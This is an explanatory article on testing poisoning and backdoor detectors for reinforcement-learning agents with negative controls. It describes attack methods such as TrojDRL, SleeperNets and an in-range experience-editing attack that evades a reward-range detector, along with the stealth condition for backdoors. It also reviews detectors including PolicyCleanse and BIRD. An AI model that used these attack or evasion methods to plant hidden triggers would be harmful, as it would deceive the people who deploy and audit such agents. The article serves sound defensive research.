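# Negative controls for poisoning detectors: testing whether a signal comes from poisoning or from ordinary variation in training

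## Poisoning, detectors and the idea of a negative control

A poisoning detector tests whether someone has tampered with a machine-learning model's training data or rewards. In experimental science, a negative control is a condition in which the suspected cause is absent, so a sound test should find nothing. For a poisoning detector, the negative control is an untampered training run that differs from the usual one in some harmless way, such as starting from different random numbers. If the detector also flags that run, its alarms on poisoned models may have little to do with poisoning.

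### Reinforcement learning in brief

Much of the work on reward tampering concerns reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, defines the state as a complete description of the world at one moment. At each step the agent observes the state or some part of it, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number marking how good or bad things now are. The return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of steps, often with later rewards counting for less:

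$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It may always give the same action for the same observation, or it may give each action a probability and draw one. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) so as to raise the expected return.

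A training run is one complete pass through this process, from the initial weights to the finished policy. Two runs of the same program seldom produce the same policy. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) explain that agents usually start from random weights and then see different data, because the environment is random or because the agents choose different actions. They compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to one rat, and one rat's trip through a maze is not enough to judge the subspecies. When they trained 30 agents with one simple algorithm on one small maze, the best and worst learning curves differed widely. The training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so running the same algorithm with a new seed gives a new agent.

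Randomness still affects results after training ends. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) study agents that play Atari games. They count the learning algorithm, the learned policy and the environment as sources of variation, and argue for reporting a trained agent's performance as a distribution of scores instead of a single figure.

### What poisoning does to a learner

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data, rewards or environment so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In reward poisoning, the attacker changes only the rewards. Suppose a learner chooses between a left path with a reward of 1 and a right path with a reward of 0.5. An attacker who wants the learner to go right changes the reward to 0 whenever it goes left. The learning algorithm still correctly maximises the rewards it receives, but those rewards now favour the right path.

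*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses attackers of this type, who see each state, action and reward, pass on a substitute reward, and try to install a chosen target policy while keeping the total change in reward small. In the attack it constructs, the attacker leaves the reward alone whenever the learner follows the target policy. The attacker therefore alters fewer rewards as the learner adopts that policy. Late in training, nearly all the recorded rewards are genuine, so someone who checked only a late sample would find very little tampering.

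Other attackers only want to make the agent perform badly. The preprint *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), on wireless network control, describes an attacker who waits until the agent is doing well and then flips the sign of its reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. This makes good actions look harmful, and learning deteriorates. But an unlucky seed or a badly chosen learning rate can also produce a bad policy, so a low return alone is not enough to identify the cause.

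Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving agent that stays on the road in ordinary conditions but turns right and drives off it when a certain pattern appears in its view. An early attack, TrojDRL, plants a backdoor by stamping the trigger onto some of the agent's observations during training, then setting the reward to +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved with small counterexamples that these fixed rewards can fail, because another action may lead to enough ordinary reward later to outweigh the bonus. The SleeperNets attack waits for an episode to finish, estimates what each poisoned step led to, and sets the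 altered reward to cancel those later consequences. It worked while altering less than 0.05% of the training steps.

Backdoor attackers have a second aim, which is that the agent should do its normal job normally. Rathbun and colleagues write this stealth condition as making

$$|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|$$

small on average over states $s$. Here $V$ is the expected return from a state in the untampered task, $\pi^+$ is the poisoned policy and $\pi$ is a cleanly trained one. An attacker who succeeds has made the ordinary return useless as a warning sign. The clean policy $\pi$ in this formula is also only one product of a random training process, and a second clean policy would sit at some distance from it as well.

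### What a detector reads

A detector's inputs depend on who is using it. Someone who ran the training can inspect the training data (the stored observations and actions) or the reward stream. Someone who downloaded a finished model can inspect its weights, its behaviour in test situations, and its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input). The detector uses any of these to compute a detector score for a model, a policy or a data point, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of unpoisoned cases for which it raises an alarm.

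Rathbun and colleagues (2025) describe a very simple detector that flags any reward outside the range an environment can naturally give. In their version of the Atari game Q\*bert, that range is 0 to 1, whereas TrojDRL and SleeperNets inserted rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. In the paper's examples, the detector catches both attacks with no false positives. One can think of its score as how far a reward falls outside the range, with the threshold at zero.

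The same paper also describes an attack that this detector misses. The attacker keeps every reward within range and edits the agent's stored experience, inserting the trigger into an observation that preceded a good outcome and replacing the action that led to that outcome with the one the attacker wants. The agent learns that the attacker's action leads to high reward when the trigger is present. The attack reached a 100% success rate in several environments.

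### Why one clean model is not enough

The range check has a natural boundary. Detectors based on weights, activations or behaviour mostly have none, so their designers have to learn from examples what "normal" looks like. A researcher might train one clean policy and one poisoned policy, and use a score that measures how far a policy's weights are from those of a trusted reference. The poisoned policy scores high, but a clean policy from a new seed would very probably score high too, since it started from different weights and saw different data. The high score shows only that two policies differ. A score based on behaviour, such as the share of test situations in which the suspect policy picks a different action from the reference, has the same problem.

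Giving both runs the same seed is of limited help. Patterson and colleagues stress that a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, and that the quality of the data depends on what the agent learned before. One altered reward changes one update of the weights, which can change a later action and therefore the states that follow. After enough steps, the two agents have trained on different data. A harmless change to one reward can have the same effect.

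A poisoned policy differs from a clean one in what the attacker planted and also in ways that any retraining could have produced. The second kind of difference, called generic change, can appear in behaviour, weights or the learning curve. A detector's user wants a poisoning-specific signature, meaning a score that rises because of the poisoning mechanism and not because of generic change. With only one clean model for comparison, nobody can tell which of these caused a higher score. Adding fifty more poisoned models does not help, because they provide no information about how clean models vary.

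### Where the idea of a negative control comes from

Laboratory scientists have long used controls for this problem. If rats fall ill after eating a sweetener dissolved in a liquid, the liquid may be the cause, so experimenters give other rats the liquid alone. *Treatments and Controls*, a teaching text, calls this a vehicle control. It calls the surgical counterpart, in which the animal goes through a mimicked operation without the treatment, a sham control. Sham poisoning applies the same idea to a training run, which goes through every step of the poisoning procedure except the one that plants the harmful behaviour.

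Epidemiologists usually cannot choose who is exposed to what. When they observe that people who do one thing fall ill more often than people who do not, a third factor, called a confounder, may cause both the behaviour and the illness. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, proposed using negative controls, already a laboratory practice, in such studies. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, trace the reasoning back to specificity, one of Bradford Hill's criteria for inferring causation, and credit the 2010 paper with making the term popular in epidemiology.

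Lipsitch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative control. A negative-control outcome is a result that the exposure under study cannot cause. A negative-control exposure is a substitute for the real exposure that cannot cause the result under study. Either kind must share the sources of bias that could distort the association of interest, because otherwise it cannot reveal them.

Jackson and colleagues used an outcome control to study flu vaccination. Vaccinated older people die less often in the flu season than unvaccinated ones, but healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. They therefore looked at deaths outside the flu season, which the vaccine should hardly affect, and found signs that relatively healthy people were more likely to get the vaccine, biasing estimates of its benefit. *Causal inference with observational data* describes how Brand and colleagues used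 the father's smoking as an exposure control when they studied the mother's smoking in pregnancy and the growth of the foetus. The father's smoking should have a negligible direct biological effect on the foetus, while the household's circumstances are much the same whichever parent smokes. An equally strong association with the father's smoking would cast doubt on a biological effect of the mother's.

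A second tradition, which Bots and colleagues attribute to Schuemie and colleagues, uses many negative controls at once. Researchers take dozens of exposures with no causal link to the outcome (37 and 67 in the two original applications), estimate from them how large an association appears when there is no effect, and compare the association under study with that spread. This approach relies on having enough controls rather than on checking that each one shares the bias of the association under study.

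### Which kind a training run resembles

In a test of a detector, poisoning is the exposure and the detector score is the outcome. A control run replaces the poisoning with another change, such as a new random seed, and is scored by the same detector. That change is a negative-control exposure, like the father's smoking in a study of smoking during pregnancy. A new seed cannot plant the attacker's behaviour, but it changes the weights and the learning curve much as poisoning would.

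One could also use an outcome control by keeping the poisoned policy and running the detector for a trigger that the attacker never used. A raised score would suggest that the detector responds to something other than the planted trigger, but the score might also rise because the backdoor responds to patterns that resemble its trigger.

The analogy with epidemiology is loose in one respect. A researcher who builds a test set decides which runs to poison, so no hidden factor need make some models more likely to be poisoned. Poisoned and clean models are still hard to compare because poisoning brings other changes with it, such as retraining and different rewards. This problem is closer to the example of the rats and the liquid. Confounding in the epidemiologist's sense arises when people apply the detector to models of unknown origin. If the poisoned models in a collection also come from different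 software or a different training recipe, the score may track those differences instead.

Three such controls matter most for detectors of poisoned policies:

- Clean stochasticity means redrawing or increasing the randomness of an untampered environment, policy or evaluation, with no attacker's aim behind it.
- A seed change repeats the clean training with the same algorithm, task and rewards but a different training seed.
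- A non-adversarial reward perturbation alters the rewards, for instance by adding random noise, without choosing the alteration to make any target behaviour optimal.

As of October 2026, no study seems to have run all three on a detector of reward poisoning, and most of the evidence on each comes from related problems.

Even the range check from Q\*bert shows why one control cannot replace another. Neither a new seed nor extra randomness in the agent's choice of actions will trigger it, because the environment never gives a reward outside its range. But if noise with an average of zero is added to every reward before the check runs, any step whose true reward is 0 has an even chance of landing below the range. The check then raises many alarms with no attacker present. It detects rewards that the environment could not have given, whatever the cause. That may be enough for an engineer guarding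 a reward channel, but it does not show that the rewards were poisoned.

### Baselines, ablations and positive controls

Papers on detectors contain other comparisons that readers can mistake for negative controls. A baseline is a reference point: the untouched clean model, or a rival detector to beat. The untouched clean model contains no poison, but it has also undergone no generic change relative to itself, so a detector's silence on it is cheap. An ablation removes one component, usually of the detector, and measures how much performance drops. It shows which component does the work and leaves open whether that component responds to poisoning or to retraining. (Removing the harmful step from the attack instead gives a sham poisoning, and there the two ideas meet.)

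A positive control is a condition known to contain working poisoning, on which the detector should raise an alarm. It is needed because a detector that never raises an alarm would pass every negative control. Each run needs to be checked to confirm that the poisoning worked, since tampering sometimes fails. Rathbun and colleagues show that TrojDRL and SleeperNets can fail when the victim's software clips rewards to the range from 0 to 1, as many implementations do. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that, in environments with a linear structure, an attacker cannot induce some target policies unless the total alteration grows in proportion to the length of training. A run in which poisoning fails can have thousands of falsified rewards in its log and still produce an ordinary policy. Such a run is not a positive control for a detector that examines only the finished policy, and the lack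 of an alarm does not count as a miss.

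## What a silent control proves

Suppose a detector flags runs where the poisoning demonstrably worked and does not flag a negative control. Whether this shows that the detector responds to poisoning itself depends on how poisoning raises the score.

### Two routes from poisoning to the score

A detector's score can rise in two ways. In the first, the altered rewards make the attacker's target behaviour the best one available, the agent learns it, and the score rises because of that behaviour or its traces in the network. In the second, the score rises because of generic change, which raises many scores whatever its cause. In a negative control, the score can rise only in the second way.

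If the two contributions simply add up, then

$$S_{\text{poisoned}} = b + g_p + m, \qquad S_{\text{control}} = b + g_c$$

where $b$ is the score of an untouched clean policy, $g_p$ and $g_c$ are the contributions of generic change in the two runs, and $m$ is the contribution of the mechanism. The difference between the two scores is $m + (g_p - g_c)$, which equals $m$ only if the control went through as much generic change as the poisoned run. Real contributions may not add so neatly, but any mismatch in generic change will still distort the comparison.

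The choice of control therefore determines what the comparison measures. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, illustrate this with coffee and blood pressure. Comparing coffee with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of caffeine. Comparing it with water measures the effect of everything in coffee except the fluid, and comparing it with sitting quietly includes the fluid too. Similarly, comparing a poisoned policy with one untouched clean model measures every difference between them. A control trained with a new seed removes the part caused by different starting weights and data. A control with a new seed and harmlessly altered rewards also removes the part caused by changing the rewards at all.

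### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from a silent control has four premises:

1. The control produces the generic change that poisoning produces.
2. The control lacks the poisoning mechanism.
3. The control passes through the same detector and the same analysis as the poisoned runs.
4. The detector raises alarms on the poisoned runs and not on the control.

The conclusion is that the alarms on the poisoned runs are due to the mechanism.

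Nobody can check that a control produces the same generic change as poisoning, because the side effects of poisoning can't all be listed. Epidemiologists have a similar problem. Bots and colleagues describe the assumption that a negative control shares the relevant biases as unverifiable, and cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why they made it. People who run training experiments are better placed, since they can measure how far the weights and behaviour moved in each run. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a preprint on language models, proposes a standard they can meet. The control should match the side effects that matter for the inference and remove only the variable under test, and researchers should measure and report whatever remains unmatched.

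In the same preprint, a reasonable-looking control would have misled. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence claiming that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. To test whether a model uses the hint when it later explains its answer, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that encodes which option the hint named, erased it, and measured how much the probabilities for the explanation's next word shifted. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing this direction had more effect than erasing a random direction with matched statistics, in all three repetitions. With only that control, the effect would have seemed specific to the hint, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it. The second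 control was imperfect too, because scrambling also changed which options the procedure paired together. The whole effect was also small, at only 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint itself. A control with a new seed could mislead in a similar way if the detector responds to a side effect that occurs only when rewards are altered.

A control can also contain the mechanism by accident. A researcher who perturbs rewards at random may reward some odd behaviour, and the agent may learn it. An alarm is then defensible, but it counts as a false positive and makes a good detector look less accurate than it is. Researchers can guard against this by writing down what counts as the mechanism before the experiment and checking the trained control policies for it. If a control contains the mechanism and the detector raises no alarm, the detector has missed it, and its alarms on the poisoned runs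 need another explanation.

"The same detector and the same analysis" sounds trivial to satisfy, but researchers often make choices along the way. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a preprint on how scientific results can look convincing without being true, insist that a control must go through the whole procedure, including the rules for selecting results. Suppose an analyst tries twenty versions of a detector on a suspect policy and reports an alarm if any version raises one. If each version has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

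$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A control scored with a single version would suggest 5%. The analyst can either fix one version in advance or try all twenty on the controls too.

Finally, a control may be silent even though something is wrong with the test. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, point out that two opposing biases can cancel and leave a control looking clean. They also argue that a finite sample can never prove the absence of an association, and that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the main comparison. Positive controls rule out the crudest failure, a detector that never fires. Hunter and colleagues describe a drug screen in which plates with no drug must grow a bacterial film and plates with a known antibiotic must not. If either control fails, the results for new drugs are in doubt. To rule out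 subtler failures, the researcher has to say in advance how high an alarm rate on the negative controls would matter, and run enough of these controls to exclude a rate that high.

### What passing and failing allow one to conclude

Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion can be too strong, because the poisoned runs may differ from the controls in some further way. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats passing a specificity control as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the preprint's criterion on one measure, where the tested direction had more effect than both controls in all three repetitions. But Eftekharizadeh found that the edits along the tested direction were roughly three and twelve times as large as those along the two control directions, which could by itself explain the larger effect. The preprint reports both the pass and the imbalance,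 and does not change the criterion. A poisoning detector would face the same problem if the poisoned policies had moved three times as far from the reference as the control policies had.

Failing a control supports an even weaker conclusion, which Eftekharizadeh words as "not established". A detector that fires on harmless reward changes may still respond partly to poisoning, but its alarms on this test, against this control, are not yet evidence of a signature specific to poisoning.

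Many researchers test a control by comparing it with ordinary clean runs and counting the lack of a significant difference as a pass. This rewards small experiments, since with few runs hardly any difference is significant. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, puts the burden of proof on the other side. Discriminant validity is the requirement that a measure does not capture something it was not meant to measure. Coston's test takes an algorithm's score and two outcomes, one intended and one impermissible. It first calibrates the score separately for each outcome, which means fitting a curve on held-out data that converts the score into a probability. For each case $i$ it then computes the difference in prediction loss,

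$$\Delta_i = L_{i,\text{impermissible}} - L_{i,\text{intended}},$$

and tests the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero or less, meaning that the algorithm predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the intended one. The algorithm passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the algorithm may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

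Coston tried the method on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from test scores and undergraduate grades. When the test used three measures of academic success as the intended outcomes, the model passed for gender but not for race. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of the students. A version of the model trained to hide race did not pass either, although both models would have passed without the calibration step. For COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending, the test could not establish that it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the required 0.025, and Coston reports the result as inconclusive.

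In the law-school result, log loss favors race over above-median grades because 93% of the students in the data are white. A calibrated score with no information about an outcome always predicts the outcome's frequency, so its expected log loss is about 0.25 for an outcome with a frequency of 93% and 0.69 for one at 50%. The chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one doesn't depend on frequency, and it is also higher for race (0.89) than for first-year grades (0.63), so the worry about race remains.

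The test carries over to poisoning detectors fairly directly. The intended outcome would be "poisoned" and the impermissible one "altered in any way". If a third of the test policies are unaltered, a third harmlessly altered and a third poisoned, the two outcomes have frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3. An uninformative score has the same loss on both, so the comparison favors neither outcome. A detector that only picks up whether a policy was altered would then not pass, however many poisoned policies it caught.

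### How much an alarm is worth

A pass or a failure is a crude summary. The likelihood ratio gives the strength of the evidence:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{poisoning})}{\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{control})}$$

By Bayes's theorem, the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a policy is poisoned rather than a case like the control. If $\Lambda = 1$, the alarm doesn't help distinguish between the two.

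Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 90% of poisoned runs, 5% of seed controls and 45% of controls with harmless reward changes. An alarm is then 18 times as likely on a poisoned run as on a seed control, but only twice as likely as on a reward control. If one run in a hundred is poisoned and the rest trigger alarms at the same rate as the seed controls, an alarm raises the probability of poisoning from 1% to about 15%. If the rest trigger alarms at the same rate as the reward controls, the probability rises to only about 2%.

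Both ratios are correct, but the strength of the evidence depends on which control is used. Someone buying policies can use the first ratio if the innocent ones differ only by seed. An engineer whose colleagues keep adjusting the reward function should use the second. For a mixed population, one has to average the false alarm rates before dividing. If 80% of innocent policies resemble the seed controls and 20% resemble the reward controls, the false alarm rate is 13% and the ratio is about 7. A paper that reports only the seed controls would lead most readers to expect a ratio of 18.

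*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies which recruit patients and healthy people separately tend to get the "healthiest of the healthy" as controls. The test then appears to give fewer false alarms than it would among people with other complaints. An untouched clean policy is a similarly easy control, so a poisoning detector that stays silent on it may still give false alarms on clean policies that differ because of ordinary variation in training.

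The example also shows why Kamitani and Shirakawa want researchers to focus on the denominator, the false-alarm rate on seed controls. Raising detection from 90% to 100% increases the larger ratio only from 18 to 20, whereas halving the false-alarm rate doubles it from 18 to 36. They add that the numerator, the detection rate, also matters when a test has low power, which may well be the case for a detector of subtle poisoning.

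Kamitani and Shirakawa name three pitfalls in measuring that denominator, the false alarm rate. The first is that a clean control sometimes cannot exist. An agent that has learned the attacker's route visits different places and ends up with different weights as a result, so no clean run can reproduce exactly those weights. They suggest using several imperfect controls and checking whether they agree on a bound. The second is that a badly designed control can itself raise the alarm rate, as added noise does with the range check on rewards. The third is that the rate depends on the level at which it is measured. A rate of five per cent on new seeds of the same task may not hold on a new task or with new training software. A report of a false alarm rate should therefore say which control was used and how far it was from the training conditions.

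### The faulty sensor

One might suppose that any run without an attacker also lacks the poisoning mechanism. A thought experiment shows otherwise.

A warehouse robot learns to carry boxes using rewards from a sensor. In one case, an attacker lowers the reward whenever the robot leaves a certain aisle. In the other, a leaking roof has wetted all the other aisles, and the sensor reads too low on wet floors. If the rewards are exactly the same at every step, and the two runs share their seed and everything else, the robot makes the same updates and ends with the same policy. A detector with access only to the training run has identical inputs in both cases, so its chance of raising an alarm is also identical, and the likelihood ratio between attack and accident is 1. More computation cannot help, because processing a record cannot add information about its cause that the record did not contain.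 Kamitani and Shirakawa make this general point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

Harmful reward faults are easy to imagine. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Control engineers have a formal version of the ambiguity. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, a preprint, estimate the unexplained input $\eta$ to a machine and compute

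$$M(\eta) = d(\eta, \text{possible attacks}) - d(\eta, \text{possible faults}),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest member of each set. A negative value indicates an attack and a positive one a fault. If an input belongs to both sets, both distances are zero and the criterion gives no answer. The method worked in one simulated fault and one simulated attack, but it needs a description of the possible faults and attacks in advance.

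A sensor fault is an unlikely explanation if the reward dropped at precisely the right moments for a complicated target policy, thousands of times over. Such a record is strong evidence of an attacker, because faults follow physical laws while an intelligent adversary designs an attack, as *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020), another preprint on control systems, notes. But this inference depends on knowing how sensors fail, which is another way of knowing the denominator. An attacker can also use that knowledge to imitate a common fault. According to *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a preprint on industrial control systems, most methods for detecting sensor attacks cannot tell an attack from a faulty measurement, and one method that does model temporary faults does not consider an attacker who imitates them.

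The run with the wet floor is therefore not a negative control, even though nobody tampered with anything. The rewards were altered so that one particular behaviour became the best available, and a detector should raise an alarm when that mechanism is present. A suitable control would alter the rewards by a similar amount without favouring any one aisle. A signature can show that the mechanism was present, but not that anyone intended it. The mechanism is what matters to an engineer deciding whether to deploy the robot, but someone who wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage needs evidence from outside the training run, such as access logs or an inspection of the sensor and the roof.

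## Clean stochasticity: randomness in an untampered policy and environment

Clean stochasticity is the easiest to run of the three controls for a detector of poisoned policies, because much of it needs no new training. It covers several kinds of randomness, and some are much harder tests of a detector than others.

### Where the randomness comes from

A trained policy with fixed weights can act differently on two visits to the same state if it samples its actions at random. The environment may also be random, since the same action can lead to different results (a random transition) and episodes can begin from different starting states. The tester sees only a limited number of episodes, so the measured average return also varies by chance. If the return has a standard deviation of 40 across episodes, the standard error of the average is about 13 over 10 episodes and about 1.3 over 1,000.

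Redrawing this randomness changes the measurement but not the policy. If a detector flags a policy on one run and clears the same policy on the next, the difference is measurement noise. A tester can also add randomness, such as by forcing a random action on one step in twenty. The weights still don't change, but the agent ends up in states it would normally avoid, so this is a harder test than a redraw.

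Noise during training changes what the agent learns. A researcher can add noise by making the agent explore more, so that it tries random actions more often, or by having the environment sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. For an agent that has to walk along a cliff, the best path without noise runs right along the edge. If one action in ten is random, that path will sooner or later end in a fall, so the agent learns to keep its distance and still does after the noise is switched off. Its weights, route and learning curve all differ from those of a clean policy trained without the added noise, even though no attacker was involved.

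| Change | Weights | Possible causes of a raised score |
|---|---|---|
| New random draws in the test | Same | Chance in the measurement |
| Extra noise in the test only | Same | Unpredictable actions, unusual states |
| Extra noise in training only | Different | Habits learned under noise, or retraining itself |
| Extra noise in both | Different | Any of these |

A researcher who trains a noisy control should therefore score it with the noise off as well as on. If the score is high only with the noise on, the detector is reacting to noise in the test and not to anything the agent learned.

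### Building clean randomness into the threshold

Some detectors deal with randomness at fixed weights by calibrating on clean episodes. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look for backdoors in the probabilities that a policy gives to its actions. They argue that a backdoored policy has to shift these probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present. At each step $t$, the detector first measures how unusual the probability of each action is:

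$$z_{t,k} = \frac{p_{t,k}-m_k}{s_k}$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$, and $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. (A small constant added to $s_k$ prevents division by zero.) For a policy with $K$ actions, the drift score of the step is half the sum of the squares, $(z_{t,1}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2)/2$. The detector combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps whose drift value is rare. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty raises an alarm by design.

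BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the agent is acting, but only after the drift has stayed above a similar threshold for several steps in a row. If each clean step had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of three given consecutive steps all exceeding it would be about 1 in 8,000. Neighbouring steps in a game resemble each other, so false alarms are more likely than that.

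The formula suggests that a noisier clean policy can be an easy control for this detector. Over the clean steps used for calibration, the drift score averages almost exactly $K/2$, because each action's squared deviation is divided by its own variance. With four actions, the average is 2. Suppose the clean policy uses all four actions equally often, so that each $m_k$ is 0.25. A policy that picks its actions completely at random gives every action a probability of 0.25 at every step, so its drift is 0. Because randomness has lowered this half of the score, a lack of alarms on the random policy would be weak evidence that the detector is specific to poisoning.

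Whether clean or backdoored policies vary more can also depend on the game. In the single-agent game Breakout, Yu and colleagues found that the drift scores of clean policies were tightly clustered and those of backdoored policies were more spread out. But in a competitive wrestling game, clean policies varied widely because their opponents did, while backdoored policies were unusually consistent. A harder control in the wrestling game would be a clean policy that behaves very regularly, for example because it faces a predictable opponent.

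### How PolicyCleanse searches for a trigger

In competitive games, an attacker can use the opponent's movements as the trigger. The BackdooRL attack trains a victim to play well normally but to fail quickly once its opponent performs a certain sequence of actions. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022; published 2023) tries to find such a sequence without access to the victim's weights or training. The paper's games are physics simulations in which two human-like or ant-like figures race, block or wrestle each other.

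The search leaves the suspect agent unchanged and trains a new opponent against it:

1. The opponent acts for a fixed number of steps, 10 in the human-like games and 40 in the ant game. It earns the negative of whatever reward the suspect receives.
2. The opponent then stops acting for 50 steps while the search adds up the suspect's rewards. This wait is necessary because a triggered agent takes some time to fail.
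3. If the suspect has done badly enough, the opponent gets a large bonus, and otherwise it gets a large penalty.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the opponent, and the cycle repeats, up to about 2,500 times.

In the human-like games, "badly enough" means that the suspect falls over. In the ant game, Guo and colleagues first run the suspect 500 times against a motionless opponent and record the negated total reward each time. The threshold is

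$$T = \text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the 500 values from their own median. For values that follow a normal distribution, this is four standard deviations above the middle, and a single random run would exceed it about three times in 100,000. An ant that plays erratically gets a higher threshold, so the rule allows for clean randomness at fixed weights. But the search tries a great many action sequences and keeps improving on the most damaging ones. Its best result will be far more extreme than a typical run against a motionless opponent, even if the suspect is clean. To learn how often the search raises false alarms, one has to run the whole search on clean agents.

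The falling rule does not account for how steady the suspect agent is. A clean but clumsy agent could fall because a clever opponent had found its weakness, and the search would record a trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad criterion, counting any opponent sequence that leads to a low return as a trigger.

### Why the search runs over many environment seeds

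Each search uses one environment seed, which fixes the game's random numbers, such as those that set the starting positions. Unlike the training seed, it can be changed without affecting the suspect agent's weights. Guo and colleagues keep the environment seed fixed within a search because the starting state can affect whether a backdoor activates. They then repeat the search with other environment seeds and call an agent infected if any search finds a trigger.

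Repeating the search with different seeds makes backdoored agents much easier to detect. With one seed, accuracy was only about 80% in three of the games, while three or more seeds were enough to detect every backdoored agent. The paper also reports much lower success rates per search, of at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for human-like agents after 2,000 rounds. These rates are hard to reconcile with three seeds being enough, since three independent searches at 36.6% would succeed only about 75% of the time. The lower rates may come from weaker versions of the attack, which the paper also tested and found harder to detect. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues counted a detection if at least one of 60 seeds produced a trigger. Even at 11.6% per search, 60 independent searches would find at least one trigger 99.9% of the time.

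The same rule also gives a clean agent 60 chances to raise a false alarm. If each search had an independent false alarm rate of 1%, the rate for the agent would be

$$1-(1-0.01)^{60} \approx 45\%.$$

With three seeds, the agent's false alarm rate would be only 3%. To keep that rate at 5% with 60 seeds, each search's false alarm rate could be at most about 0.085%, or roughly one in 1,200.

These figures depend on the searches being independent, and 60 searches against the same agent probably aren't. If one clean agent in a hundred has such poor balance that it falls in every search, and the other 99 never fall, the false alarm rate per search is still 1% on average, but the rule flags only 1% of clean agents instead of 45%. The rate per search is therefore not enough to predict how many clean agents the rule will flag. Researchers need to apply the full rule to each clean agent and count how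 many it flags.

Guo and colleagues evaluated 50 benign and 50 backdoored agents for each game and type of agent, running searches over 500 environment seeds. They report that no search found a trigger in a benign agent. A false alarm rate of 45% would almost certainly have shown up among 50 benign agents, but a rate of 5% would produce no alarms about 8% of the time.

All the backdoored agents used an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory of earlier steps, while the benign agents in the racing and blocking games used a simpler network without that memory. LSTM agents may tend to fall when an opponent behaves strangely, which could have contributed to the perfect separation between benign and backdoored agents in those games.

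In the wrestling game Sumo, both groups used an LSTM. But the backdoored agents often failed when the opponent did anything unusual, and even an untrained search policy could make them fail. Guo and colleagues suggest that these agents had adapted too closely to ordinary opponents. The search may therefore have detected general fragility rather than the planted trigger. A benign LSTM agent trained against very few opponents would be a useful control, because it might be just as fragile without a backdoor.

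### BIRD and the cost of a noisy policy

In 2023, Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD*, proposed a detector that also works in single-agent games. It needs the agent's value network, which is trained alongside the policy to predict future reward. When an attacker falsifies rewards, these predictions become distorted too. BIRD searches for a small change to the agent's observations that makes the predicted reward as high as possible. It then runs the agent with and without this change and compares the actual rewards:

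$$\phi = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{with}} - \bar{R}_{\text{without}}}{R_{\max}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average total reward over several runs and $R_{\max}$ is the largest difference in reward possible in that environment. For a clean agent, the change should help or do nothing. For a backdoored agent it should resemble the trigger, so the predicted reward goes up while the actual reward collapses. BIRD raises an alarm if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower.

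Chen and colleagues tested five clean and five backdoored policies in each of nine settings. They report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number, with 1 meaning no errors. With so few policies, one can infer the errors from the scores. If "backdoored" is the positive class, as is usual, the score of 0.909 for Q\*bert means BIRD caught all five backdoored policies and flagged one clean one. The score of 0.667 for the blocking game means it flagged at least one of the five clean policies.

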